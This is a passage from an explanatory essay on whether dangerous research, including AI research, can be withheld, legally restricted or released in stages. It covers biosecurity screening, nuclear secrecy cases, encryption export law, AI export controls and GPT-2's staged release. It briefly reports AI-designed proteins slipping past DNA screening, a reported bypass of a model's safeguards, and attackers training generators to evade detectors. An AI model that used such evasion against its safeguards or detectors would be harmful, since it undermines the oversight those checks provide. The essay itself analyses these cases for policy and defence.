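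The plan also needed a secure way to give the full papers to people with a legitimate need for them, and none existed. The majority and minority agreed on this. The board expected more results that should reach some researchers but not everyone, and urged the government to set up a system for sharing them quickly.

### Managed access to protein designs

Thirteen years later, a company and a nonprofit provided a working example. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025) concerns the programs that DNA makers use to screen orders for dangerous sequences. A Microsoft-led team used AI design software to produce thousands of altered versions of dangerous proteins, such as the poison ricin, and found that many got past the screening programs. The team did all of this on computers. Nobody showed that the altered proteins would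 be harmful, as Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out.

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, writes in *When AI Meets Biology* that the team then borrowed a practice from computer security, where people who find a flaw keep quiet until the software's maker has repaired it. The project began in late 2023, and for ten months the team worked in confidence with screening companies and biosecurity organizations to develop tests and fixes. It disclosed the problem only when the improved software was in wide use.

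That still left the data and code, which other scientists would need to check the work but which someone could also misuse. The team consulted government agencies and biosecurity organizations. Some wanted everything published so that scientists could reproduce and extend the study, while others wanted restraint. The team settled on managed access, in which a custodian holds the material and gives it out on request. The custodian is the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva. Any researcher may apply, stating their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant work. IBBIS has sorted the material into tiers of increasing danger, from summaries to working software, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to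 share what they receive. The rules allow IBBIS to release material once the risk has fallen, and to hand its role to another organization if it has to close. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the arrangement indefinitely.

Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed such an arrangement. It is hard to tell how well it works, because Horvitz wrote when the scheme was new and gives no number of applications, approvals or refusals. The scheme would offer little protection if the committee approved nearly everyone, and months of delay could stop other scientists from checking the paper. The affiliation requirement may also disadvantage capable people outside established institutions.

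More is known about the wider effort to report and repair flaws. In *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi describe a consortium that maintains a common definition of dangerous sequences. Its members have since handled other disclosures, including one that began with a separate group's study of toxins split into pieces, and have drawn up agreements for sharing such data. Alexanian and colleagues also say that, unlike in computer security, many screening programs tend to share the same flaws, so a single leaked result could defeat several at once. Much of the Microsoft team, with people from DNA makers and IBBIS, returned to the subject in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), and evidently more fixes were needed after the one in 2025.

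*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, proposes tiers of access for the design software itself. That would be a larger restriction than limiting access to the data from one study, because many more scientists need the software.

### When restraint lasted, and whether AI research is similar

Scientists held back results longest when few people could do the work, everyone could see the harm, no rival was about to publish, and anyone trying to copy the work still needed a scarce material. None of the cases fully met all four conditions.

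| | Fission, 1940 | Bird flu, 2011–2012 | Protein designs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few people able to do the work | Yes | Few laboratories, though the techniques were well known | No, many biologists can run design software |
| A harm all could see | Yes, once France was falling | In general yes, but not for these papers | Yes, as a gap in screening |
| No rival about to publish | Yes, enemy scientists were silent too | Yes, the board had both papers | Apparently |
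| A scarce material still needed | Uranium-235 or plutonium | The virus and a high-security laboratory | DNA made to order |
| How long restraint lasted | Until the government took over | About half a year | Since 2023, now only for data and code |

AI research mostly fails the first condition. Anyone with one good chip can try a new training method on a small model. Shevlane notes that people who publish at the main AI conferences may come from anywhere in the world and don't have to belong to a university. In 1940 nearly every important American physics paper passed through the office of one editor, John Tate of the *Physical Review*, so Breit could reach the field by writing a few letters. AI researchers, by contrast, commonly post their own papers online while a conference is still reviewing them. The condition comes closer to holding for the largest training runs, which only a few companies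 can afford. Those companies may be the only ones to learn which methods work at that size.

Visible harm is a hard test to apply because scientists can disagree about how likely a harm is. In April 1939 the French physicists feared Hitler as much as Szilard did, but they still published because they thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. AI researchers today disagree, much as Fermi and Szilard did, about whether caution means discounting a remote danger or preparing for it. They can also seldom point to a particular weapon. They can agree more easily about a narrow result, such as a trick that defeats the safeguards of one company's model. The company can repair the model and the researchers can then publish, as the Microsoft team did. A better training method has no comparable repair, so researchers who withheld one would have no natural date for publishing it.

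The third condition fails most clearly. Publishing a paper helps an AI researcher gain status, jobs and promotion, and nobody offers the compensation Szilard wanted for his younger colleagues. Fear of rivals can also do damage when there is hardly any competition. In early 1939 both Fermi and the French believed that laboratories everywhere were counting neutrons, but only Paris and Columbia were. An AI laboratory that finds something new is no better able to tell who else has found it.

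Rivalry between companies, however, can encourage secrecy. A physicist in 1939 gained by publishing first, whereas a company gains by selling first and may keep its methods secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Secrecy keeps a method from outsiders but does not stop the company from using it. Likewise, the physicists who withheld their results on graphite and plutonium from Germany in 1940 went on to use those results to build the bomb.

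AI comes closest to meeting the last condition, because the most capable models still need thousands of specialized chips. But unlike the minimum amount of uranium-235 or plutonium needed for a bomb, which is set by physics, the compute needed for a given AI capability can be reduced by published research. It has fallen severalfold a year, partly because of the papers that a pact would have to cover. Scarce chips can make it worthwhile to keep a method secret for a time, but the scarcity protects less each year unless researchers also stop finding ways to use fewer chips.

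## Can a government lawfully forbid publication or recall what is already public?

Agreements among scientists bind only those who join them, but a government can forbid publication and punish anyone who disobeys. The United States government already claims that power over knowledge of nuclear weapons, though nobody knows whether it would survive a challenge in the Supreme Court. American export law stops applying to most other scientific work once it is public.

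### Secret from the moment it exists

Information normally becomes secret only when officials decide it should, but nuclear weapons data are secret without any such decision. The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, created a category called Restricted Data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the plutonium or enriched uranium they need, and on the use of those materials to produce energy, except for what officials have expressly released. Lawyers call these data "born secret" because they are secret as soon as anyone has them, even someone who worked alone from library books.

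According to Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?*, people who disclose Restricted Data face fines and prison if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a person who is about to break the law. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work.

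Since 1954 officials have been able to release whole subjects from secrecy at once, partly so that companies could build power stations. They also exempt most new ways of separating uranium isotopes until a method shows a reasonable potential for separating practical quantities. This lets early research proceed openly, but someone has to notice when a method has reached that point, and by then its inventors may have described it in print.

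The government once managed to recall a text. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission objected to an article on the hydrogen bomb that the physicist Hans Bethe had written for Scientific American. The magazine changed the article and burned the 3,000 copies it had already printed. The recall worked because the publisher agreed to it and still had the copies.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, asked freelance journalist Howard Morland to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Morland had a degree in economics and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. For six months he read public sources, toured weapons plants with the Department of Energy's permission, and questioned people who worked there. He never had access to classified documents, though somebody may have let slip a classified idea. By the end he had worked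 out the general principle of the hydrogen bomb.

A draft reached George Rathjens, an MIT professor who had for years challenged his students to design a hydrogen bomb. He urged the magazine not to publish and, when the editors refused, sent the draft to the department. In March 1979 the editors sent officials the final version for comment. The officials said it contained Restricted Data, the editors said they would print it anyway, and the department went to court. On March 9 Judge Robert Warren temporarily stopped publication, remarking that he would have to think long and hard before giving the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, then the dictator of Uganda.

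An order that forbids publication in advance is a prior restraint, and American courts presume such orders are unlawful. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation or its people.

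At a hearing on March 26 the government conceded that much of Morland's information was public, but argued that the danger came from explaining certain concepts together for the first time. Theodore Postol, a physicist supporting the magazine, swore that any competent physicist could derive the article's contents from an encyclopedia entry by Edward Teller. Warren heard no cross-examination of the experts and declined a proposal to have a panel of specialists examine the dispute.

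The government claimed only that the article would substantially increase the risk of other countries getting hydrogen bombs, or getting them sooner, not that it would cause an immediate disaster. Warren nevertheless found that this met the Supreme Court's test and granted an injunction. He reasoned that a mistaken ruling against the government could lead to the annihilation of everyone, which would also make the right to publish meaningless. In this argument, the size of the harm makes up for doubt about its likelihood. A judge who accepted the same argument for AI could justify restraining almost any paper that some experts considered a step toward catastrophe.

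The secret came out while the injunction was in force. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed report on weapon design on the shelves of the Los Alamos library, where it had been since officials declassified it by mistake. Warren ruled that the mistake had not put the report in the public domain. Scientists at the Argonne National Laboratory complained in a letter that the government's statements to the court had confirmed that Morland's design was substantially right, and that nobody could have deduced this from unclassified sources. A student newspaper, *The Daily Californian*, printed the letter in full despite a court order.

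Chuck Hansen, a California programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons as a hobby, then described his own deductions in a letter to a senator and sent copies to several newspapers. The government obtained an order against *The Daily Californian*, but on September 16 a small Wisconsin paper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed the letter. The government dropped its cases because there was no longer a secret to protect, and *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in November. A year later the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone.

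The injunction held against one magazine for about six months. No higher court reviewed it, so Warren's ruling binds no other judge. Courts have yet to decide whether Congress may make an idea secret when a private person works it out from public facts, or how likely a catastrophe must be to justify a prior restraint. The case showed that a lawsuit over a secret can confirm that the secret is accurate, which would be a problem for AI methods as well. If ten untested training tricks were online and the government moved to suppress one, readers would learn that it probably works.

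### Could a language model be born secret?

Zhang and Henderson argue that a model which explains how to build a nuclear weapon may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled the explanation from public sources. If a developer runs the model on its own servers and filters the answers, perhaps only the answers are secret. Nobody can reliably filter an open-weight model, so its weights might be secret as soon as training puts the information in them.

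The law also requires intent or a reason to expect injury. This would seem to protect a company that only trained a model on web text, but Zhang and Henderson point out that Warren more or less treated the requirement as met once he had decided that the information was dangerous. A developer that has publicly warned about nuclear risks from its own models would also find it harder to claim that it had no reason to expect injury.

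This argument extends a single ruling, never reviewed on appeal, well beyond its facts. Unlike Morland, who chose what to write, a developer does not choose what each weight encodes. The argument also covers only what a model reveals about nuclear weapons. The Act does not cover a better way to train models, however dangerous the results. Even for nuclear information, Zhang and Henderson end by doubting that restrictions are the right tool. They suggest that if an ordinary person with a capable model can reconstruct such secrets, the government might do better to intervene at a later stage.

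### Code in books and code on disks

Encryption is a closer precedent for AI, because it is also mathematics that anyone can turn into software. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, warned a professional society of engineers that publishing encryption research might break arms export rules. The agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, considered asking Congress for legislation, but the idea had little political support, so he settled for a voluntary system in which researchers sent papers to the NSA before publication. The system collapsed after about a decade, as the field grew and businesses began to need encryption.

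The government still controlled software, and in the early 1990s it classed strong encryption programs as munitions, which Americans needed a license to send abroad. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, which lets people encrypt their email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and closed the case in 1996 without charging him.

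The export rules did not cover printed books. The State Department told the engineer Phil Karn that he could export a textbook containing encryption programs but needed a license to export a disk holding the same programs. In 1995 MIT Press published the human-readable source code of PGP as a book. Two years later, without anyone breaking the law, volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 printed pages of a newer version's code and rebuilt the software from them.

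Two lawsuits tested whether the government could require a license to publish code. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, both as a paper and as source code, but officials told him he needed a license. In 1999 two of the three judges on a federal appeals panel ruled in his favor. They held that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other. They also held that the export rules were an unlawful prior restraint, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had no right to prompt review by a judge. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never produced a decision.

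Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. Officials allowed him to export the printed chapter of his textbook but not the electronic programs. In April 2000 a different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information. The court also said judges must consider what the code can do when someone runs it, and it sent the case back to a lower court to be argued under the new rules. The common summary that "code is speech" is therefore accurate but incomplete, because neither court finally decided how far the government may restrict such speech.

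*Restricting Dangerous Research* takes the encryption controls as evidence that a country can hardly stop research from spreading abroad, and adds that AI research spreads faster, since a single post can reach millions of people within hours. The argument is convincing about ideas, but although the government failed to control knowledge of encryption, it did control the products most people used for some years. For much of the 1990s, American companies sold weakened versions of their web browsers to foreigners, because an identifiable company with products and assets has to obey export rules.

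### What American export law leaves alone

Export controls now deliberately exempt most published knowledge. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules for civilian technology that also has military uses. These rules do not cover information once someone has published it, which means making it available to the public without restricting its further distribution. Posting it on a public website is enough. A manuscript is exempt even before publication if its authors have sent it to a journal intending to publish it.

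The rules separately exclude fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics that people ordinarily publish and whose researchers have accepted no restrictions on publication. A university group that develops a new training method can therefore discuss it with foreign students from the start. A company that intends to keep the same method secret can't use the exclusion, so if the method were on the control list, explaining it to a foreign engineer in California would legally count as an export. The list currently has no general entry for methods of training language models.

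The same idea is in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in September 1985, when officials worried that the Soviet Union was learning from American universities. Under the directive, the results of federally funded fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should classify the work if national security requires control. This avoids a vague middle category of results that are neither secret nor free to share. Later administrations reaffirmed the policy, but another president could cancel it because it is a presidential directive. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organization, has published a call to base research security on the risk of particular activities and to identify more clearly the information that matters to national security, so that espionage laws can protect it.

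Patents are an exception, because under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 the patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if an agency finds that disclosing it would harm national security, even if the inventor developed it privately. Officials review the orders each year, and several thousand are in force. In 1978 the NSA obtained one on an encryption device by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, but withdrew it within months after protests. The process begins with a patent application, so secrecy orders are easy to avoid. AI researchers usually post a paper instead, and companies that want secrecy can rely on trade-secret law.

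### Weights, then chips

In January 2025 BIS extended export controls to the weights of the most capable models. A company would have needed a license to export the weights of a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. BIS thought no existing model met the criteria but some soon would. The rule also covered certain weights produced in other countries with American chips. It did not necessarily cover the architecture or supporting code.

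The rule exempted published weights, as well as the weights of any unpublished model trained with fewer operations than the largest published one. If a developer had released a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every rival's unpublished model below that figure would have become exempt. The drafters evidently saw no point in restricting weights when foreigners could download an equivalent. But a developer that needed a license to give its weights to one foreign customer could legally publish them to the whole world without one.

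The control never took practical effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it only in November 2026, as part of a new rule about chips, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), but people often describe the 2025 announcement as the repeal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the new rule took effect on November 19.

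The new rule concerns companies based in China that rent advanced American chips instead of buying them. These companies needed a license to buy the chips, but could use them without one over the internet, in data centers in other countries. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop them from getting around the limits on shipments. Suppliers and data centers now need a license if a center provides such companies with more computing power than the equivalent of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3 was more than two and a half times that size.

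Even this rule may exceed the agency's powers. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise companies that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. If a court found that BIS lacked this authority, the government would lose part of its control over chips, where its case is generally strongest.

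The government has also used export law against particular models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, officials were concerned about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use in finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and disabled both models for everyone. The law firm knows of no earlier use of export controls like this. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a leading AI model is exactly what they are meant to cover. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's June 30 notice that the department had lifted the controls,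 and *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that customers regained access to Fable 5 from July 1.

A government recalled a model that was already on sale, though the recall lasted less than three weeks. This was possible because the weights were on servers Anthropic controlled, so the company could turn off access for everybody. With an open-weight model, officials would have had to find every copy.

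The White House also told Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, Zvi thought that requiring permission for new models could be right if the government did it well, but complained that it had avoided every earlier chance to prepare an orderly process. His title uses "prior restraint" loosely, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether a language model's output counts as speech.

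### Rules outside the United States

International export rules similarly exempt published knowledge. The United States and about forty other countries coordinate their export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on lists of sensitive goods and technologies. The controls do not apply to technology in the public domain or to basic scientific research, defined as work done mainly to learn fundamental principles and not primarily aimed at a practical goal. Much AI research has a practical goal and would not count as basic research, but the public-domain exemption covers it once it is published.

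This leaves open whether a government can require a license to publish. The Netherlands required one in 2012, when Ron Fouchier wanted to send his bird flu paper to *Science* in Washington. He applied under protest and received the license. A Dutch court later upheld the requirement, reasoning that the results were not yet public and that research with a practical aim was not basic science. In 2015 an appeals court set that ruling aside without settling the question. Under the lower court's reasoning, European governments could require licenses for unpublished AI papers if they first added the technology to their control lists.

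The European Union's AI Act regulates products more than knowledge. It does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, or to models built and used solely for scientific research. Once a general-purpose model is on the market, its developer must publish a summary of the material used in training. This summary must cover some of what DeepSeek left out of its report.

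China controls some algorithms directly. In August 2020 its government added technology for recommending content to individual users, along with several speech technologies, to its list of technologies that companies need a license to export. The United States was then pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok, and the change gave Beijing a say over whether a sale could include the app's recommendation algorithm. The controls have not stopped Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba from releasing model weights and technical reports, which suggests that Beijing uses the list to protect particular commercial assets and has so far let research circulate.

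### Could the United States classify AI research?

In December 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said in an interview with the journalist Bari Weiss that Biden administration officials had told him they could classify the mathematics behind AI, as the government had once classified parts of physics. He did not name the officials, and this is only his side of a private conversation. The administration's published policy was more permissive. In July 2024 the Commerce Department advised against restricting open-weight models for the time being, and the January 2025 rule exempted them.

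The officials could not have done it with the powers they had, whatever they said. The 2009 executive order on classification lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and it bars them from classifying basic research that has no clear connection to national security. They may reclassify released information only if they can reasonably recover it. Congress would have to pass a new law to cover private researchers the way the Atomic Energy Act does.

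Congress would also have to authorize restrictions on publication explicitly. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance, and in *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of their powers. The Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration cited when it required companies to report large training runs, is a weak basis for secrecy because Congress meant it to secure supplies for national defense.

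A law against publishing AI research would then face the First Amendment. Engineers write training algorithms for each other as well as for machines, and students learn them in courses, so on the reasoning in *Bernstein* and *Junger* the algorithms are probably protected speech. Weights have a weaker claim because nobody reads billions of numbers to learn what their author thinks, and the numbers resemble the machine-readable form of a program, which the judges in *Bernstein* did not protect. If so, the Constitution gives published algorithms more protection than trained weights, although the weights are what someone can misuse immediately.

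To stop a paper in advance, the government would probably have to meet the standard of the Pentagon Papers case by showing that publication would surely and directly cause grave damage. With the hydrogen bomb, it could point to actual explosions. The damage from publishing a training method depends on other people obtaining chips and data, building a model and misusing it, so even an expert who thought the damage quite likely could hardly testify that it was certain.

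The government's best precedent is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). An American group wanted to teach peaceful conflict resolution to organizations the government had listed as terrorist. The Supreme Court upheld a ban on such help without requiring proof that an attack was near, because any support could free a group's resources for violence. A ban on explaining how to use AI for biological weapons might survive on similar reasoning. A ban on publishing a more efficient training method would be harder to defend, because the ruling concerned help given to particular groups under those groups' direction, while a paper is addressed to everybody.

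Licensing finished models looks safer legally than classifying research. Courts have often allowed rules about what software does even when they treated its code as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. A test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack also concerns conduct more than opinions, though a test of what it writes about pathogens comes closer to regulating content. If a court treated a license as a restraint on speech, the government would still have to give applicants clear standards, a quick decision and access to a judge, and justify each refusal.

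Ordinary procedure might be too slow for either kind of rule. An important new regulation can spend up to 90 days in White House review before the public sees it, 30 to 60 days open for comment, and up to 90 more days in a final review. Together these steps can take 240 days, or about eight months, not counting the time officials need to write the rule. Because of this delay, even on a cautious estimate of algorithmic progress, a compute threshold could be out of date by a factor of two on the day it took effect. Agencies can skip some steps for military matters, foreign affairs and emergencies, and Congress can exempt them from others.

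Enforcement is also difficult because a public trial can reveal more of the secret, so officials often discipline leakers within their agencies. Even a successful prosecution may not recover what was leaked. In early 2023 the airman Jack Teixeira shared secret documents about the war in Ukraine in an online chat room. He pleaded guilty the following year, but newspapers around the world had reported on the documents before his arrest.

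## Does releasing AI research in stages or in part reduce harm?

The law doesn't regulate most AI research, so researchers usually decide how much of their work to publish. They can release a paper but withhold the code, or release a small model but withhold a large one. They can also use staged release, publishing a result or a model in parts over time, with the riskier parts last. Withholding something may keep a dangerous tool from someone who would misuse it, but it may also keep useful knowledge from people who would have prevented the misuse.

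### What publication gives attackers and defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to compare these two effects. They ask only whether publishing research that has harmful uses leads to more or less of that harm. They set aside the other benefits of publication, such as economic growth, so a paper might do badly by their test and still be worth publishing. They also concentrate on deliberate misuse and leave out wider effects such as unemployment or military instability.

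How much a publication helps attackers depends partly on counterfactual possession, the chance that they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, either by discovering it themselves or by learning it from other attackers. It also depends on their capacity to absorb and apply the work. They have to find and understand it, and they may still need money, equipment or further knowledge to act on it. Some attackers can also use defensive knowledge to attack, for example by studying a detection system to learn how to evade it.

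Publication most helps people who can apply an idea but could not have found it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a paper describes a new attack. An amateur has a 5 percent chance of making it work with the paper and no chance without it, so the amateur gains 5 percentage points. An intelligence agency is certain to succeed with the paper but had a 90 percent chance without it, so it gains 10 points. A competent criminal group's chance rises from 10 percent to 80 percent, a gain of 70 points.

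Which attackers benefit from a publication depends on what it contains. Even very capable attackers benefit from an idea that only a handful of the best scientists could have had, and amateurs benefit too if the publication includes a program that anyone can run. One AI paper may come with an idea, code and weights, and each helps different people. A skilled group can write its own code once it has the idea, but less skilled people need the code, and people who can't pay for training need the weights. AI agents that can follow a published method probably let less skilled people use a paper released without code, so withholding the code protects less than it did in 2020.

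Defenders also gain only if they would not otherwise have had the knowledge and can use it. A publication may give them an idea for a defense or alert them to a danger they had overlooked. The benefit then depends on how many more people start looking for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how much it costs to spread. A company can fix its website by changing the code in one place, but if the remedy is a better lock, every building owner has to buy one.

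### Flaws that people can repair and flaws they cannot

Computer security researchers usually publish the software flaws they find, after warning the software's maker. Shevlane and Dafoe think this often makes people safer. The maker can typically write a fix within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, because software contains a steady supply of flaws and finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery.

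Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Publishing nuclear weapons research favors attackers even more, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country make a bomb but does not help its neighbor build a better shelter.

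The weaknesses that people exploit with AI are often more like flaws in locks than flaws in software, because AI can be used to imitate people and the resulting deception is hard to prevent with a update. Criminals have used generated speech to pose as a company's chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which is useful and can't be patched. AI-written disinformation poses a similar problem, since researchers can warn the public that a news story may be false, but readers who heed the warning may also stop believing true stories.

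Some researchers hope that software will detect AI-written text and generated voices. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that attackers can train their system to escape the detector, and that even a good detector may be impractical. To catch a caller imitating an executive's voice, for example, somebody would have to monitor ordinary telephone calls and would sometimes accuse genuine callers. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that many misuses will have some solution, and that large technology companies may discover the relevant methods before attackers do. They tentatively conclude that publication will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases in AI, and more often than in computer security. They base this on reasoning about how hard defense would be and did not measure any harm.

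A method that makes training cheaper fits the framework badly because it helps everyone who trains a model, whatever they intend, and there is no single misuse to defend against.

### Which decision would suit the whole field?

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish risky work should ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They think researchers should ignore the common argument that another group would soon publish the same thing.

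Suppose ten laboratories are about to discover the same dangerous method. Each can truthfully say that withholding it would change nothing, because the other nine will publish. If all ten reason this way, the method gets published even if they would all have preferred that nobody publish it. Similarly, when a hundred papers each add a little to what is already known, every author can call their own contribution negligible, even though the papers together make misuse possible.

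Nobody forces other laboratories to withhold a finding when one does. A laboratory that stays silent alone loses the credit and prevents nothing, which is roughly what the French physicists feared in 1939. But laboratories are poor judges of what their rivals are about to do, as the French were then. Asking what would happen if the whole field held back is therefore a good guide for a conference or a group of companies that can set a common rule. It can also help a single laboratory check whether it is using "others will publish anyway" as a convenient excuse, though it can't show that restraint will succeed.

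Shevlane and Dafoe also advise authors to judge the line of research a paper belongs to, because the weaknesses of one model may not last. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, one critic objected that propagandists would have little use for it because they could not steer what it wrote. Other teams soon built models that could write an article to fit a given headline.

### The staged release of GPT-2

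On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on text from about eight million web pages. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It published a paper describing the model, along with the weights of a much smaller version, but withheld the larger versions, the training code and the training data. It then released the remaining weights in stages.

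| Date in 2019 | Size of the version released |
|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million weights |
| May | 355 million |
| August 20 | 774 million |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, although GPT-2 had no flaw to fix. OpenAI used the time to watch for misuse, let outside researchers study the model, and work on detecting generated text. By November its detector recognized about 95 percent of the text from the largest version, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on the detector alone. The company also said it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

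Other people could rebuild the withheld parts from the paper. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had trained his own version and would release it. He decided not to after talking to OpenAI and others, and his model turned out to be much weaker than the original. On August 22, two days after OpenAI's third release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, published a full-sized copy. They adapted another team's code and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided free. They also collected their own version of the training data, OpenWebText, which Patel and Han later used in their experiments.

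The Brown students wanted to show that a malicious group could easily do the same, and that withholding part of the work was therefore futile. Gokaslan pointed out in an interview with Shevlane and Dafoe that computer security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw. But the two students were well inside the Goldilocks zone, because they could train a large model from a published description and had access to a lot of free computing. Their success shows that a capable group could copy GPT-2 within six months, but not that the typical writer of fake reviews could have done so.

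The code they adapted came from Grover, a model that a team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had described in May. The Grover team made nearly the opposite choice, building a fake news generator to study the threat and publishing the code for building it. At first they gave the largest version only to researchers who asked by email, but they released it to everyone some months later. They argued that attackers would build such models anyway and that defenders needed one to practice on. In their tests, the best existing detectors told generated articles from human ones 73 percent of the time, while a detector built from Grover did so 92 percent of the time.

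That result supports publication, but a later finding from the same team weakens that argument. If an attacker runs the generated articles through the detector and keeps only those that pass, those articles are harder to detect unless the defender can train on many of them. Publishing a generator and its detector together gives attackers what they need to do this.

OpenAI's delay probably kept a full-sized general model from the public for about six months. The company said in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-sized copy by then. It is impossible to tell whether the delay prevented any harm. The lack of evidence of misuse may mean that the caution worked, that the model was of little use to propagandists, or that nobody noticed the misuse.

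In his dissertation, Shevlane examined how the arrangement worked as an institution and compared it with two other experiments, OpenAI's platform for using the later GPT-3 and new ethics rules at AI conferences. He found minor successes but slow progress overall, with resistance from researchers and from the institutions that reformers hoped to change. In his view, the existing scientific field, where sharing code and models is customary, is an insecure foundation for such controls. Staged release works only if other groups cooperate. His study was not designed to measure whether the restrictions reduced harm, but it helps explain why OpenAI stopped depending on other people's restraint. With GPT-3, the company kept the weights on its own servers, and a copy cost far more to train.

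### Reasons to publish anyway

When a company publishes its work, outsiders can check its claims and see what it is building. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a benefit, because nobody can hold a company responsible for the ethics and safety of projects they don't know about. A company can offer to show its work to selected auditors instead. That keeps dangerous details private, but it lets the company choose its critics unless someone else appoints the auditors.

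Openness also helps safety research. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, at first criticized OpenAI's delay because he thought such models were not dangerous. When his own team published a language model of similar size in September 2019, he accepted that there were dangers but said they were a reason for openness, since researchers needed the tools to expose and guard against misuse. His argument is persuasive where researchers can find a defense that people will adopt. But attackers get the same copy, and with open weights they can remove the developer's safeguards. A developer could give researchers private access, though a service that only answers questions is a poor substitute for those who want to study the weights.

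Another argument for publication is that if only a few companies know how to build the best systems, they may gain wealth and influence that no government or competitor can check. Publication lets universities, small firms and poorer countries take part, although they still need chips. Open weights spread power more widely than open papers, but they also give it permanently to people who would abuse it.

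In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought the answer depends on how far ahead one looks. He expected openness to be mostly good in the short term. Copying an idea costs almost nothing, so charging for it excludes people who could have benefited at no expense to anyone. The usual objection is that inventors need this income to fund their work, but AI companies have other reasons to publish, such as attracting researchers who want to be known for their results. Bostrom assumed that near-future systems would do little damage, which was reasonable in 2017 but is less so now that officials have suspended a model over its use in finding software vulnerabilities.

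His long-term worry was a race to build very advanced AI. Suppose the leading developer is twelve months ahead, and making its system safe would take six months. It can stop to do the work and still finish first. If everyone publishes their methods and the lead falls to two months, a developer that stops for six months loses the race, possibly to one that skipped the precautions. Openness therefore tends to leave less time for safety work when it matters most.

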